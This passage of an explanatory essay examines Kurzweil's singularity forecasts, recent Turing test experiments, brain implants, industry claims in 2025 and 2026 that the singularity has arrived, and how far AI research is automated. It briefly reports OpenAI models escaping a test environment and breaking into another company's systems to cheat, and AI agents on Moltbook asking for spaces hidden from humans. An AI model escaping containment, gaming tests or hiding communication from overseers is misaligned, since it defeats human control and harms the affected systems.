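4. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank has to equal or beat that of at least two of the foils.

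The computer has to pass both the verdict and the ranking by the end of 2029, and the ranking is harder to pass. If all three judges take the computer for a human but find each foil slightly more convincing, it fails. Even a perfect imitator could lose by chance, because judges who couldn't tell the difference would sometimes rank two of the people above it.

The rules require at least three trials, or 72 hours of interviews, per session, but don't specify how many trials the computer must pass. They also bar judges and foils whose intelligence a machine has enhanced, even through "the use of an external computer". In 2002 this seemed meant to exclude cyborgs. On a strict reading, it might now exclude anyone who uses a chatbot to help them think, although Kurzweil and Kapor can amend a rule that proves infeasible.

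Turing himself was much less specific. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the five minutes of conversation and 70% detection rate that people often treat as his pass mark come from his forecast for about the year 2000. In the original parlour game, a man pretends to be a woman. Turing's criterion was whether the interrogator would go wrong as often with a machine in the man's place.

### What the Turing tests have found

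The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen have run the best-known recent experiments, all with short text chats. Judges took the candidates for human in these shares of games:

| Design | AI model | Result for the model | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public online game, about five minutes, one partner | GPT-4 with its best instructions | 49.7% | People: 66% |
| Controlled experiment, one partner | GPT-4 | 54% | People: 67%; ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s: 22% |
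| Three-party test, two partners at once | GPT-4.5 playing a persona | 73% | Guessing: 50% |

In the three-party test, which Jones and Bergen first reported in 2025, the judge chats with a person and a machine at the same time and has to pick the person (PsyPost, *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*). GPT-4.5's score of 73% means that judges chose it over the person nearly three times in four. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reported that a language model also passed in Finland.

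*Identity from the Outside* (2026) notes that GPT-4.5 failed the test without instructions to adopt a particular persona. In the public online game, judges said they had relied mainly on writing style (35%) and on social and emotional traits (27%), rather than on intelligence. This fits Kurzweil's point in the new book that a machine that instantly solved any mathematical problem would give itself away, so it has to hide much of what it can do in order to pass.

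None of these experiments comes close to the conditions of the bet. The judges were strangers who had minutes rather than hours, and *Identity from the Outside* reports that judges with experience of the game or of language models detect machines better. If each of the bet's three judges independently had a 73% chance of taking the computer for a human, it would fool at least two of them 82% of the time. If two hours of expert questioning cut the chance per judge to 30%, that figure would fall to 22%, and the computer would still have to meet the ranking requirement.

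Passing as human is harder for machines in speech than in text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people judging spoken dialogues classified 73% of them correctly, including 84% of those between a human and a machine. The best AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 63% right. Kurzweil and Kapor agreed to use text in their bet, so these results don't affect it.

Today's models can easily hold a two-hour conversation, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Their knowledge and reasoning are also unlikely to reveal them as machines. A New York Times profile of Kurzweil said in July 2024 that no machine had yet discovered its own mathematical theorem, but AI has since discovered many. The remaining challenge is mostly to write in a human style and avoid seeming too able. Kurzweil will probably win his bet if someone builds a system for the purpose and pays for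 the session.

He sometimes makes a stronger claim for the same year, telling Science Friday that a computer will be able to do "anything a human can do". That is less certain, because models still fail at many long jobs that a competent professional would finish, and physical work is further behind. He was also partly right for the wrong reason, since neural networks reached their current abilities without the models of the brain that he was counting on.

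Kurzweil also forecasts that digital copies of particular people, with their memories and personalities, will be possible this decade. Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității* describes such a copy, which he calls "You 2". The Turing tests provide no evidence for this forecast, because a model that can fool strangers while playing an invented character might not be able to imitate a real person well enough to fool a close relative.

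### A thousand electrodes

Kurzweil expects simple brain-computer interfaces to affect daily life within the coming decade "much like smartphones do today". So far they are experimental treatments for a small number of paralysed people. In 2004 the BrainGate research team implanted 96 electrodes in the brain of Matthew Nagle, who learned to move a cursor by thinking about it. Elon Musk's Neuralink began human trials in January 2024 with an implant that has 1,024 electrodes. The company said twelve people had received one by September 2025, and the number has grown since.

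The first of them, Noland Arbaugh, controlled a cursor at about 8 bits per second, compared with roughly 10 for Neuralink's engineers using a mouse. Speech implants can be even more useful. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis reported that 256 electrodes let a man with a paralysing nerve disease produce text by trying to speak. He produced about 32 words a minute, compared with around 150 in normal speech, and about 97% of the words were correct.

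These results are remarkable for the patients, but they restore an ability that most people have. None of the implants adds memory or reasoning, and all of them mainly carry information out of the brain, while Kurzweil's prediction requires it to flow in as well. He told Futurism that Parkinson's patients already have computers in their brains. They do, but those devices send electrical pulses through a handful of contacts to calm a faulty circuit and don't transmit thoughts.

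The human neocortex has about 16 billion neurons, so a thousand electrodes give roughly one for every 16 million neurons. The electrode count rose from 96 to 1,024 in twenty years, doubling about every six years. If a real merger needed one channel for every thousand neurons, that would take another fourteen doublings, or more than eighty years at this pace. To get there by 2045, the count would have to double every sixteen months. Two implants make a very rough trend, and nobody knows how many channels would be enough, but the gap is large under any reasonable guess.

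People already get a great deal from AI through a screen, because a question takes few bits to ask even if the answer takes a data centre an hour of work. One could therefore object that merging with AI might not need a wider channel. But an AI used this way is a very good adviser, not a larger part of anyone's mind. If using it counts as merging, the merger has already happened without nanotechnology.

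Kurzweil expects billions of nanobots to enter the brain through its capillaries, which are less than a hundredth of a millimetre wide, rather than surgeons to implant ever more electrodes. The nanobots would have to find their places, read the neurons around them, send signals back to those neurons and communicate with the cloud. Nobody has built one. Mediafax notes that researchers are studying nanorobots for carrying drugs to particular parts of the body, and that the enhanced minds are only predictions.

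The closest device in people is probably an implant from Synchron, a mesh tube with 16 electrodes that doctors pass up through a vein in the neck and leave in a large blood vessel next to the brain. Deblina Sarkar's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology came closer in 2025, in mice. The researchers attached cell-sized electronic devices to immune cells and injected them into the animals. The immune cells carried the devices into an inflamed part of the brain, where infrared light made the devices stimulate nearby neurons. This shows that devices so small can reach the brain through the blood and act there, but these could not read neural activity or transmit it.

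Even if Kurzweil's whole scheme worked in mice tomorrow, the nineteen years left until 2045 would be a tight schedule for proving it safe in healthy people and then persuading large numbers of them to have it.

### How Kurzweil scores himself

Kurzweil's reputation rests partly on his 2010 review of 147 predictions that he had made in the late 1990s about the year 2009. He told Lev-Ram (2017), in *Why Futurist Ray Kurzweil Isn’t Worried About Technology Stealing Your Job*, that 86% of them were correct, 78% "exactly to the year". That is about 127 correct predictions, a dozen of which came true late or had yet to come true.

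*Ray Kurzweil in 2006* (2018) explains how Kurzweil treated late predictions. In another of his tallies, he counted 89 of 108 predictions (82%) as entirely correct by the end of 2009 and 13 more as "essentially correct", meaning that they were likely to come true within a few years. Including those brings the total to 94%. Counting near misses is reasonable for judging whether a forecaster sees where technology is going, but less so for a forecaster whose main claim is about timing.

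The failed prediction Kurzweil described to Lev-Ram shows how generous the grading could be. He had predicted self-driving cars by 2009, but called this "not completely wrong" because a few experimental ones existed. Letters from Prometheus calls him notoriously reluctant to admit mistakes.

Other people have graded him lower. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers to assess the predictions for 2009 in Kurzweil's 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Their verdicts were split about evenly between right and wrong, which Armstrong thought pretty good for ten-year forecasts. In 2020 he repeated the exercise with the book's predictions for 2019, which he divided into 105 statements. These predictions did much worse, and the 34 volunteers judged more than half of them plainly false. For instance, Kurzweil had expected that by 2019 keyboards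 would be rare and people would communicate mainly through displays in their glasses and contact lenses.

One of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 is a fair description of 2025. He wrote that there would be widespread reports of computers passing the Turing test, but that the tests would not satisfy knowledgeable observers.

Several of the dates in the 2005 book have now come due as well:

| Forecast in 2005 | What happened |
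|---|---|
| Supercomputers match the brain's hardware around 2010 | About right. Japan's K computer passed 10¹⁶ operations per second in 2011 |
| Medicine can overcome most major diseases in the 2010s | Wrong. Heart disease and cancer still kill more people than anything else |
| $1,000 buys the brain's hardware by 2020 | Late |
| Models of every brain region exist by the mid-2020s | Late. He was already giving 2029 in his Big Think interview |
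| Nanotechnology matures in the 2020s | Not on course |
| A computer passes the Turing test by 2029 | On course |

Kurzweil does best when predicting what computers can do and worst when predicting changes in people's bodies and habits, a pattern that any overall percentage hides. Letters from Prometheus makes a similar point, that he isn't especially good at judging how society will respond to an invention. His 2029 forecast, a thirty-year prediction about software, looks better than many of his ten-year predictions about gadgets. The 2045 event, as he now defines it, depends on medicine, nanotechnology and people's willingness to let machines into their brains, so his success at forecasting AI is weak evidence for it.

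### Other forecasters' dates

Most experts used to think his AI forecast was much too early as well. Kurzweil told Science Friday that when specialists discussed his 1999 forecast at a Stanford conference, their average estimate was that it would take a hundred years. When he repeated his predictions in 2006, at a gathering for the field's fiftieth anniversary, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati heard "polite snickers", according to the NZ Herald article. Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the work behind modern neural networks, had once dismissed the forecast too, but by 2024 he said it "no longer looks so silly".

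Kurzweil cites a 2018 survey in which experts put human-level machine intelligence at around 2060. The forecast on the website Metaculus was 2029 by May 2022 and later went as low as 2026, which he jokes put him in the "slow-timelines camp". He also recounts that in October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, an AI expert at MIT, estimated that a machine able to describe the content of an image was at least two decades away, and that Google presented one the next month.

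Some more recent forecasts are later. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) answered 2047.

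Those years are close to 2045 but don't support Kurzweil's date, because he expects that milestone much earlier than the singularity. The institute asked about machines doing people's work, not about connecting brains to machines. Kurzweil thinks that an AI able to pass the Turing test will already be "far beyond the best humans in most fields", and that AI will surpass people by almost every measure in the 2030s. The panel therefore expects roughly the same achievement ten to twenty years later than he does. Its forecasts also assume that the milestone arrives by 2100, which makes the medians earlier than they would be if the panel could also answer "after 2100" or "never".

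The panel's forecast may well be too late. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before AI produced a run of mathematical proofs that autumn, and forecasters have mostly had to move their dates for AI earlier. On the other hand, the milestone covers "every occupation", so a single profession in which the best humans keep their lead would delay it.

We can't infer much about a merger from any of these forecasts. Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton computer scientist, objects in the NZ Herald article that trends like Kurzweil's don't always continue as people expect. Brain interfaces don't yet have a long trend to extrapolate.

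### The yearly countdown

Since 2024, news sites have retold the forecast with a smaller number each year. Orf had it as "within 20 years" in July 2025. Sputnik Türkiye's *Fütürist Kurzweil’den ‘insanlık tekilliğe 19 yıl içinde ulaşacak’ iddiası* (2026) made it 19 years in January, and the Croatian newspaper Glas Slavonije ran Orf (2026), in *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina*, in November. The subtraction is correct. Several other details that travel with it are not:

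- **He coined the word.** Popular retellings often give Kurzweil the credit. TIME had it nearly right, reporting that Vinge attached the word to Good's intelligence explosion in the 1980s. Ulam had used it in 1958.
- **It comes from quantum physics.** Orf, Sputnik Türkiye and Origo's *Megvan a dátum* (2026) all make this claim. Kurzweil names mathematics and the physics of black holes. He mentions quantum mechanics a few lines later, to argue that a black hole's mass isn't infinite, which may be where the mistake began.
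- **The singularity is due in 2029.** IBTimes UK's *Artificial intelligence will help us become funnier, sexier, says Google engineering head* confused his two dates in 2017. So did Futurism, which later corrected its article.
- **Human-level AI needs a trillion calculations per second.** Kurzweil said this himself on Science Friday, but his estimate for a brain in 2005 was ten thousand times higher, and a good phone now exceeds a trillion. He was describing a graph of computing power per dollar, so he probably meant a trillion for each dollar.

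Orf concludes that no evidence currently contradicts Kurzweil's forecasts. That view is defensible for 2029, but for 2045 it ignores that the price of computing has fallen much less than Kurzweil projected when he derived the date, and that no working nanobot exists.

One merit of Kurzweil's forecast is that its date has not receded, unlike the dates predicted for fusion power, to which Quiggin compares superhuman AI. The date was 43 years away when Kurzweil gave it to More in 2002, and it is 19 years away now.

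## Claims that the singularity has arrived, 2025 and 2026

Kurzweil still predicts the singularity for 2045, but some people who run AI companies now say it has arrived. In January 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, posted a six-word story on X: "near the singularity; unclear which side." Elon Musk announced the singularity's arrival a year later, and Altman did the same in July 2026. Neither defined the term, so readers have to infer what they meant from what prompted each remark and from an essay Altman wrote between his two remarks.

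### A steep curve that feels flat

Altman, in *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay he put on his blog in June 2025, began: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." ("Takeoff" usually means the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.) No single event seems to have prompted the essay. Altman mentions OpenAI's recent models and the first AI agents that could do real intellectual work. His main subject is why people living through a singularity would hardly notice it:

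1. AI makes researchers more productive. Scientists had told him they were getting two or three times as much done as before, and AI researchers can use AI to build better AI.
2. Other feedback loops help. AI earns money that pays for more data centres, and robots may one day build more robots and the factories that make chips.
3. Progress therefore keeps speeding up, but people quickly get used to each advance. They are amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph, and soon they are asking when it will write a novel.
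4. So the future always looks wildly different and the past looks tame. Exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards, but it's one smooth curve."

The last step is mathematically sound, because an exponential has the same shape at every date. Kurzweil had made a similar argument when he denied that the singularity involved any rupture.

But if the curve looks the same from every date, the view from today isn't evidence that people have just passed a special point. The neuroscientist Anil Seth warns in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* against treating the feeling of being at a critical point as evidence, because "that's just a property of wherever you are on an exponential curve." Altman's smooth curve has no event horizon, so his argument doesn't support his opening sentence.

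Altman also writes that if AI lets people do a decade's research in a year, or in a month, the rate of progress will "obviously be quite different". The singularity would stay gentle only while AI's effect on the speed of research was weak, because a stronger effect would shorten the doubling time. A doubling every year gives a factor of 32 over five years. If research then became ten times as fast, the next five years would contain fifty doublings, a factor of about a million billion.

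In June 2025 Altman called the use of AI tools to build better AI "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and added that this wasn't the same as an AI rewriting its own code with no human involved. Fortune (2025) nevertheless explained what Altman called the event horizon as the point "at which AI begins to improve itself". In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger thezvi complained that Altman was trying to convince people everything would be fine when by default it would not be.

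Altman also expected systems that could produce new insights in 2026, and perhaps robots doing real-world tasks in 2027. The first forecast was right, which suggests that he hadn't yet passed the event horizon if he meant Vinge's wall, the point beyond which the future can't be predicted.

In January 2025 Altman was confident that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. By August he was saying that "AGI" was not a useful term, according to *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025). He went on using "singularity", though it has even less of an agreed meaning.

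### Musk on X

Musk wrote "We have entered the Singularity" in early January 2026. He was replying to David Holz, founder of the image-generation company Midjourney, who had posted that he finished more personal coding projects over the Christmas break than in the previous ten years. Holz's post is good evidence that programming had become much faster, but Musk didn't say what else he had in mind.

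At the end of the month, Musk was reacting to Moltbook, a new social network where AI agents post messages to one another. *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk* (Ma, 2026) describes bots trading advice on automating Android phones, a bot complaining about its human, and another asking for private spaces where people couldn't read what agents wrote. On Friday 30 January, the businessman Bill Lee wrote "We're in the singularity" and Musk replied "Yeah." The next day, Musk called it "just the very early stages" and added that people were using "much less than a billionth of the power of our Sun."

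The remark about the Sun is the closest he came to offering a measure. It is certainly true, since people use about 2 × 10¹³ watts and the Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶, roughly 19 trillion times as much. If energy use grew by 2% a year, it would take about 500 years to reach a billionth of the Sun's output, so by this measure the very early stages could last for centuries.

Moltbook was weak evidence for any kind of singularity. As Ma notes, people may have written some of the most sensational posts, or told their bots to write them. Agents can also talk to one another without getting better at anything. Musk had been replying to Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who was struck by the scale of the network but mostly saw "a complete mess of a computer security nightmare".

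Musk posted "We are in the Singularity" again on 22 July, in response to a post about recent AI advances. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* quotes a version of the claim with a reason, "AI is already superhuman at many things." But computers have been superhuman at arithmetic since the 1940s and at chess since 1997, so the same reason could have been given decades ago. Computers now outperform humans at more tasks, and at more important ones, but Musk didn't say how many would be enough for a singularity.

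### Altman's "like, in the singularity"

On 25 July 2026, Altman told the *Relentless* podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into another company's systems to cheat on the test. In the interview, Altman mostly talked about how it felt to see an old speculation come true. Mint's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI is now at 'singularity' stage* quotes him as saying he and his colleagues used to discuss this moment at the lunch table "in a very not-serious way". He expected it to be "hugely positive" and called some other companies' visions of the future "quite terrifying".

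OpenAI was preparing to go public at the time, which gave him a reason to sound excited. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that Musk and the AI companies were "talking nonsense just to keep the hype afloat". The companies do have a motive to exaggerate, but some of their other extravagant-sounding claims have turned out to be true.

Shivam argues in *AI singularity explained* that Altman was making a claim about a word, not a new capability, and that Altman and his peers use the word differently from the people who coined it. This is half right. Altman's smooth curve has little to do with Vinge, but it fits the accelerating-change sense, and Ulam's 1958 sentence was also about ever faster progress, so Altman revived an old meaning. His wording is confusing because he describes a smooth exponential using "takeoff" and "event horizon", which come from the other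 two schools.

*Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) contrasts the gradual change Altman describes with Kurzweil's singularity, which involves an "unmistakable break". But the two men agree on the shape of the curve of progress. They disagree about which point on it to call the singularity, and Kurzweil sets a much higher threshold.

Other industry leaders used the terms differently. Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, said in May that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity" and that the AI agents of the day were a dress rehearsal. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in March that AGI had effectively arrived, but he later dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers the term "the AI exponential", Axios reports.

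### The critics' definitions

In their University of Sydney article objecting to the word "surpass", Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter test Altman's claim against Vinge's 1993 essay. They read the essay as requiring machine intelligence to exceed human intelligence and to improve itself repeatedly. They argue that today's models can't improve themselves because training fixes their internal numbers before anyone uses them. The model that broke out of OpenAI's test was unchanged by the experience. A better model requires another training run, with more data, tens of thousands of chips and people to start it.

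The philosopher Nick Bostrom also thinks the lack of continual learning matters. He told Business Insider, as quoted in The Week, that working with current AI is like working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job." He saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement. He also thought people might not be able to tell from the inside when they had crossed into the singularity, as with a black hole.

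Fixed weights are a practical handicap, but they don't rule out Good's loop, because his machine designs a better machine and doesn't have to change itself. Evolution is similar, since species evolve even though no animal rewrites its own genes. Riemer and Peter's better argument is that people start and direct every round of improvement. If a model could plan and run the training of its successor, it wouldn't matter that its own weights stayed the same.

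The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives had said what they meant, and that as far as he knew nobody but him had even asked. Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, therefore tried several meanings himself:

| Meaning | Why Marcus thinks it hasn't happened |
|---|---|
| Technology grows beyond human control | People can still switch AI off, and fail to mainly out of greed |
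| People merge with AI through brain implants | They clearly haven't |
| Nobody can see into the future any more | He doesn't think things have gone that far |
| Machines far surpass people at every intellectual activity | AI could do at most two of ten tasks he had listed |
| AI brings an age of abundance | It hasn't come, and some employers are quietly rehiring people |

He is clearly right about the merger and abundance, but he may be too confident about control. In July, more than 1,100 researchers at the leading companies asked governments to prepare ways to slow AI development in case automated research starts to outpace the institutions meant to track it. Shivam quotes one of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". People could collectively turn everything off, as Marcus says, but no person or company can do so alone, and each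 has a reason to wait for the others.

The ten tasks come from a bet that Marcus made with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. They include writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, drafting a persuasive legal brief without inventing cases, and making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel prize. Marcus made his count in the summer, before a mathematician working with AI announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. Mathematics has no Nobel prize, but a proof sought since 1859 would surely rank with a discovery worthy of one.

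The list is a reasonable test of Good's definition, which requires a machine to surpass people at every intellectual activity, but a poor test of whether an intelligence explosion has begun, because that depends on one skill, designing AI. A machine could build better and better successors without being able to write a decent screenplay. Seth's standard is similarly high, since he says that the singularity has to be good at everything and "change everything".

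Several critics say a singularity also requires AI to have its own goals. Brian Jackson of the Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that in a real singularity AI would set its own goals and be able to sustain itself. The economist Ajay Agrawal, whom Shivam quotes, objects that AI systems "do not want anything". Whether AI has its own goals matters a great deal for human control, but Good's argument doesn't require AI to have them. He hoped for a docile machine that would build its successors because people had told it to.

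Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, concluded that Altman himself didn't believe the threshold had been met, because Altman had said in June that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. This is a strong reply if "singularity" means Good's loop, but not if it means a period of rapid progress.

### The people who find the word apt

Some people outside the companies have also defended the claim. James Barrat, who has written for years about the dangers of advanced AI, agreed with Altman because he took OpenAI's security incident as proof that AI had already "slipped from our control". The technology executive Robert Szczerba wrote at Forbes that Altman's gentler singularity might be under way, with AI steadily changing work and research, but he saw no evidence of a runaway cycle.

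*I've Started Saying “The Singularity” Without Irony*, by the podcaster kmoptimal, is the most careful attempt to make the word useful again. He dropped the idea around 2007, when he expected oil shortages to wreck industrial civilisation before Kurzweil's predicted dates. He returned to it because of AI's progress by 2026, but left out the nanobots and uploaded minds. He defines the singularity both as the whole process by which AI comes to direct civilisation and as the point at which AI does more than half of the thinking that determines what people research, build, finance and govern. He believes that the process has begun but that AI has not yet reached the halfway point.

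His first definition is almost too easy to satisfy, because any growth in the number of decisions people leave to AI could count as an early stage. The halfway point is more interesting. There is no unit for consequential thinking, but one can make a rough judgment field by field. Machines already write most of the code at the leading AI companies, but they decide very little in most governments. Human-level AI could also bring about this kind of singularity by being cheap and plentiful, without a superhuman mind or runaway growth.

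Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* compares 2026 with Vinge's 1993 forecast that people could create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and finds the timing off by only a few years. The article cites the OpenAI model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and coding agents that may soon be able to improve AI without supervision. It concludes that people are "on the verge" of no longer being the most capable actors in the world. Vinge's outer limit was 2030, so his forecast is more plausible now than it was when ChatGPT appeared.

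By November the phrase was appearing on the covers of business magazines. In *Welcome to the singularity*, Kahn (2026) reports that Silicon Valley's leaders see a turning point at which AI drives change faster than people can keep up. That is close to one of Kurzweil's 2005 descriptions, in which unenhanced people can no longer follow technical progress. Kurzweil was more restrained. On whether people can merge their brains with AI, he said in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) that putting language into machines was "a way of us expanding who we are". He again treated machines as an extension of humanity, but did not claim that the singularity he predicted for 2045 had come early.

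### How much of AI research is automatic

Good's meaning is the easiest to check against 2026, because it depends on who builds AI. According to Axios, people still choose the research goals, validate the results and look after the computing systems that train new models. Several new ventures aim to automate those jobs. One of them, Discovery Loop, plans to use its automated research system first to improve its own AI designs. Investors are funding these ventures, which suggests they don't think AI can do this work without people yet.

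Within the loop, however, AI now does a great deal. Shivam collects these figures from Anthropic:

- Claude, the company's AI model, writes more than 80% of the code that goes into its products and internal systems.
- On a test of speeding up the code that trains models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times faster on average. A skilled person managed about four times.
- On an open-ended problem in AI safety, Claude agents closed 97% of the gap between a baseline and the best possible result. Two researchers working for about a week had closed 23%.

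In the safety experiment, people still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. Anthropic itself says that its models' judgment in choosing goals lags well behind, and that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable". Good's loop also requires continuing gains, but the model can't repeat its 52-fold speed-up on the same code because most of the waste is gone.

Some of the evidence for acceleration looks more dramatic than it is. Anthropic went from one leading model to the next in 444 days, then 186, then 73, with each gap about 40% of the one before. If that pattern had continued, the company would have released infinitely many models within the next seven weeks, but the gap settled at around 60 days during 2026. As Shivam points out, a company can also release models more often without improving them faster, since version numbers are partly a marketing decision.

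METR's measurements are more informative. METR estimates the longest task, measured by how long it would take a human expert, that an AI agent can complete at least half the time. This length rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to roughly twelve hours in early 2026, doubling about every three months. That is extremely fast, but Altman's smooth curve would also produce a constant doubling time. Evidence of a self-reinforcing loop would have to include a doubling time that kept shrinking for reasons other than more money and chips.

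Google DeepMind examined its own work and found that AI was not yet building itself. Decrypt (2026) reports the October findings in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of DeepMind's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

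The 88% figure mainly shows that people are still involved in most changes, but DeepMind's engineers could still be working much faster. If every change used to take the same amount of an engineer's time, taking people out of 12% of the changes would let the same staff make 1.14 times as many. If AI also halved the time they spent on the other 88%, they could make 2.3 times as many. The steady index is better evidence that the process hasn't sped up.

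In an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). He meant that AI helps to build its successors, which is a looser sense of the term than AI building them with little or no human work.

His remark and the October findings may both be right, though they seem to conflict. If ideas in AI research are getting harder to find, AI could be supplying much of the extra research that the lab needs to keep the index rising at its old rate. Things may also have changed between October and late November, or the executive may have been less careful in an interview than his company's analysts were. The labs may differ too, since METR had guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration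 at Anthropic.

Even people warning about superintelligence place the runaway stage in the future. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that "Superintelligence is arriving." But according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, he was describing forthcoming models when he said AI could automate AI research and improve itself beyond human abilities. Crowcroft, who sees nothing new in using tools to make better tools, agrees that AI improving AI is "a thing slowly arriving". By these accounts, 2026 is before Good's intelligence explosion, or at most at its very beginning.

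### Thirty-two problems in six months

Mathematics is the field where progress has been abrupt. In July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about when a system of polynomial equations can be reversed. The Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture, a 30-year-old claim about routing through networks, and a 153-year-old conjecture of James Clerk Maxwell's were also disproved that month. The Algorithmic Bridge, which lists these results, judged that AI was "genuinely entering superhuman territory in mathematics." On 1 August OpenAI published ten results on long-standing problems, all from an early version of its Astra model. In November, according to Common Dreams, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof, which he had worked on with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis about how the prime numbers are distributed.

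People still had a part in the ten results. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's explanation that people used the model to turn its arguments into manuscripts, which the model then formalised for a proof checker. Finding the solutions took about $2,000 of computing at OpenAI's prices. Willison (2026) takes this to be the cost per problem and notes that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

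*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), published in December, avoids that difficulty by starting from a list of problems instead of a list of successes. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and checks which have been resolved. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the previous six months, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. That is an annual rate of 64, which is sixteen times the earlier single-year record of four and about seventy times the 1992 to 2025 average.

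Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of people's results over the past decade. These figures don't support the suspicion, raised by the results of July, that AI mostly did the easy part by searching for counterexamples.

This is an abrupt and noticeable break in the trend, but it doesn't show that AI itself began to improve faster. Famous open problems have all resisted the best mathematicians, because anything easier would already have been solved. A machine that improved at a steady rate would therefore solve almost none of them until it overtook the best people, and then many within a short time. The jump is good evidence that AI has passed the best humans at much of mathematical research, which would be a singularity in the parity sense. Either steady improvement or a self-reinforcing loop could have produced the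 jump, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which did.

The pace can't last on this list either, because at 32 every six months, the other 68 problems would be gone in about thirteen months. A comment reproduced on Willison's weblog describes good open problems as "mined in a non-renewable fashion". Mathematicians and machines can pose new ones, but it takes years to find out which are deep and which are merely hard. By this measure, progress will slow down because the famous problems run out, whatever happens to AI's abilities.

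Whether the same thing could happen in AI research depends on how closely the work resembles mathematics. Some of it is similarly easy to check. A model can try thousands of versions of a training program and keep the fastest, which is presumably how Mythos Preview did so much better than a skilled engineer. Other parts are slower to check. A computer can verify a formal proof without running an experiment, but a lab usually has to train a large model to learn whether a new training method makes a better one.
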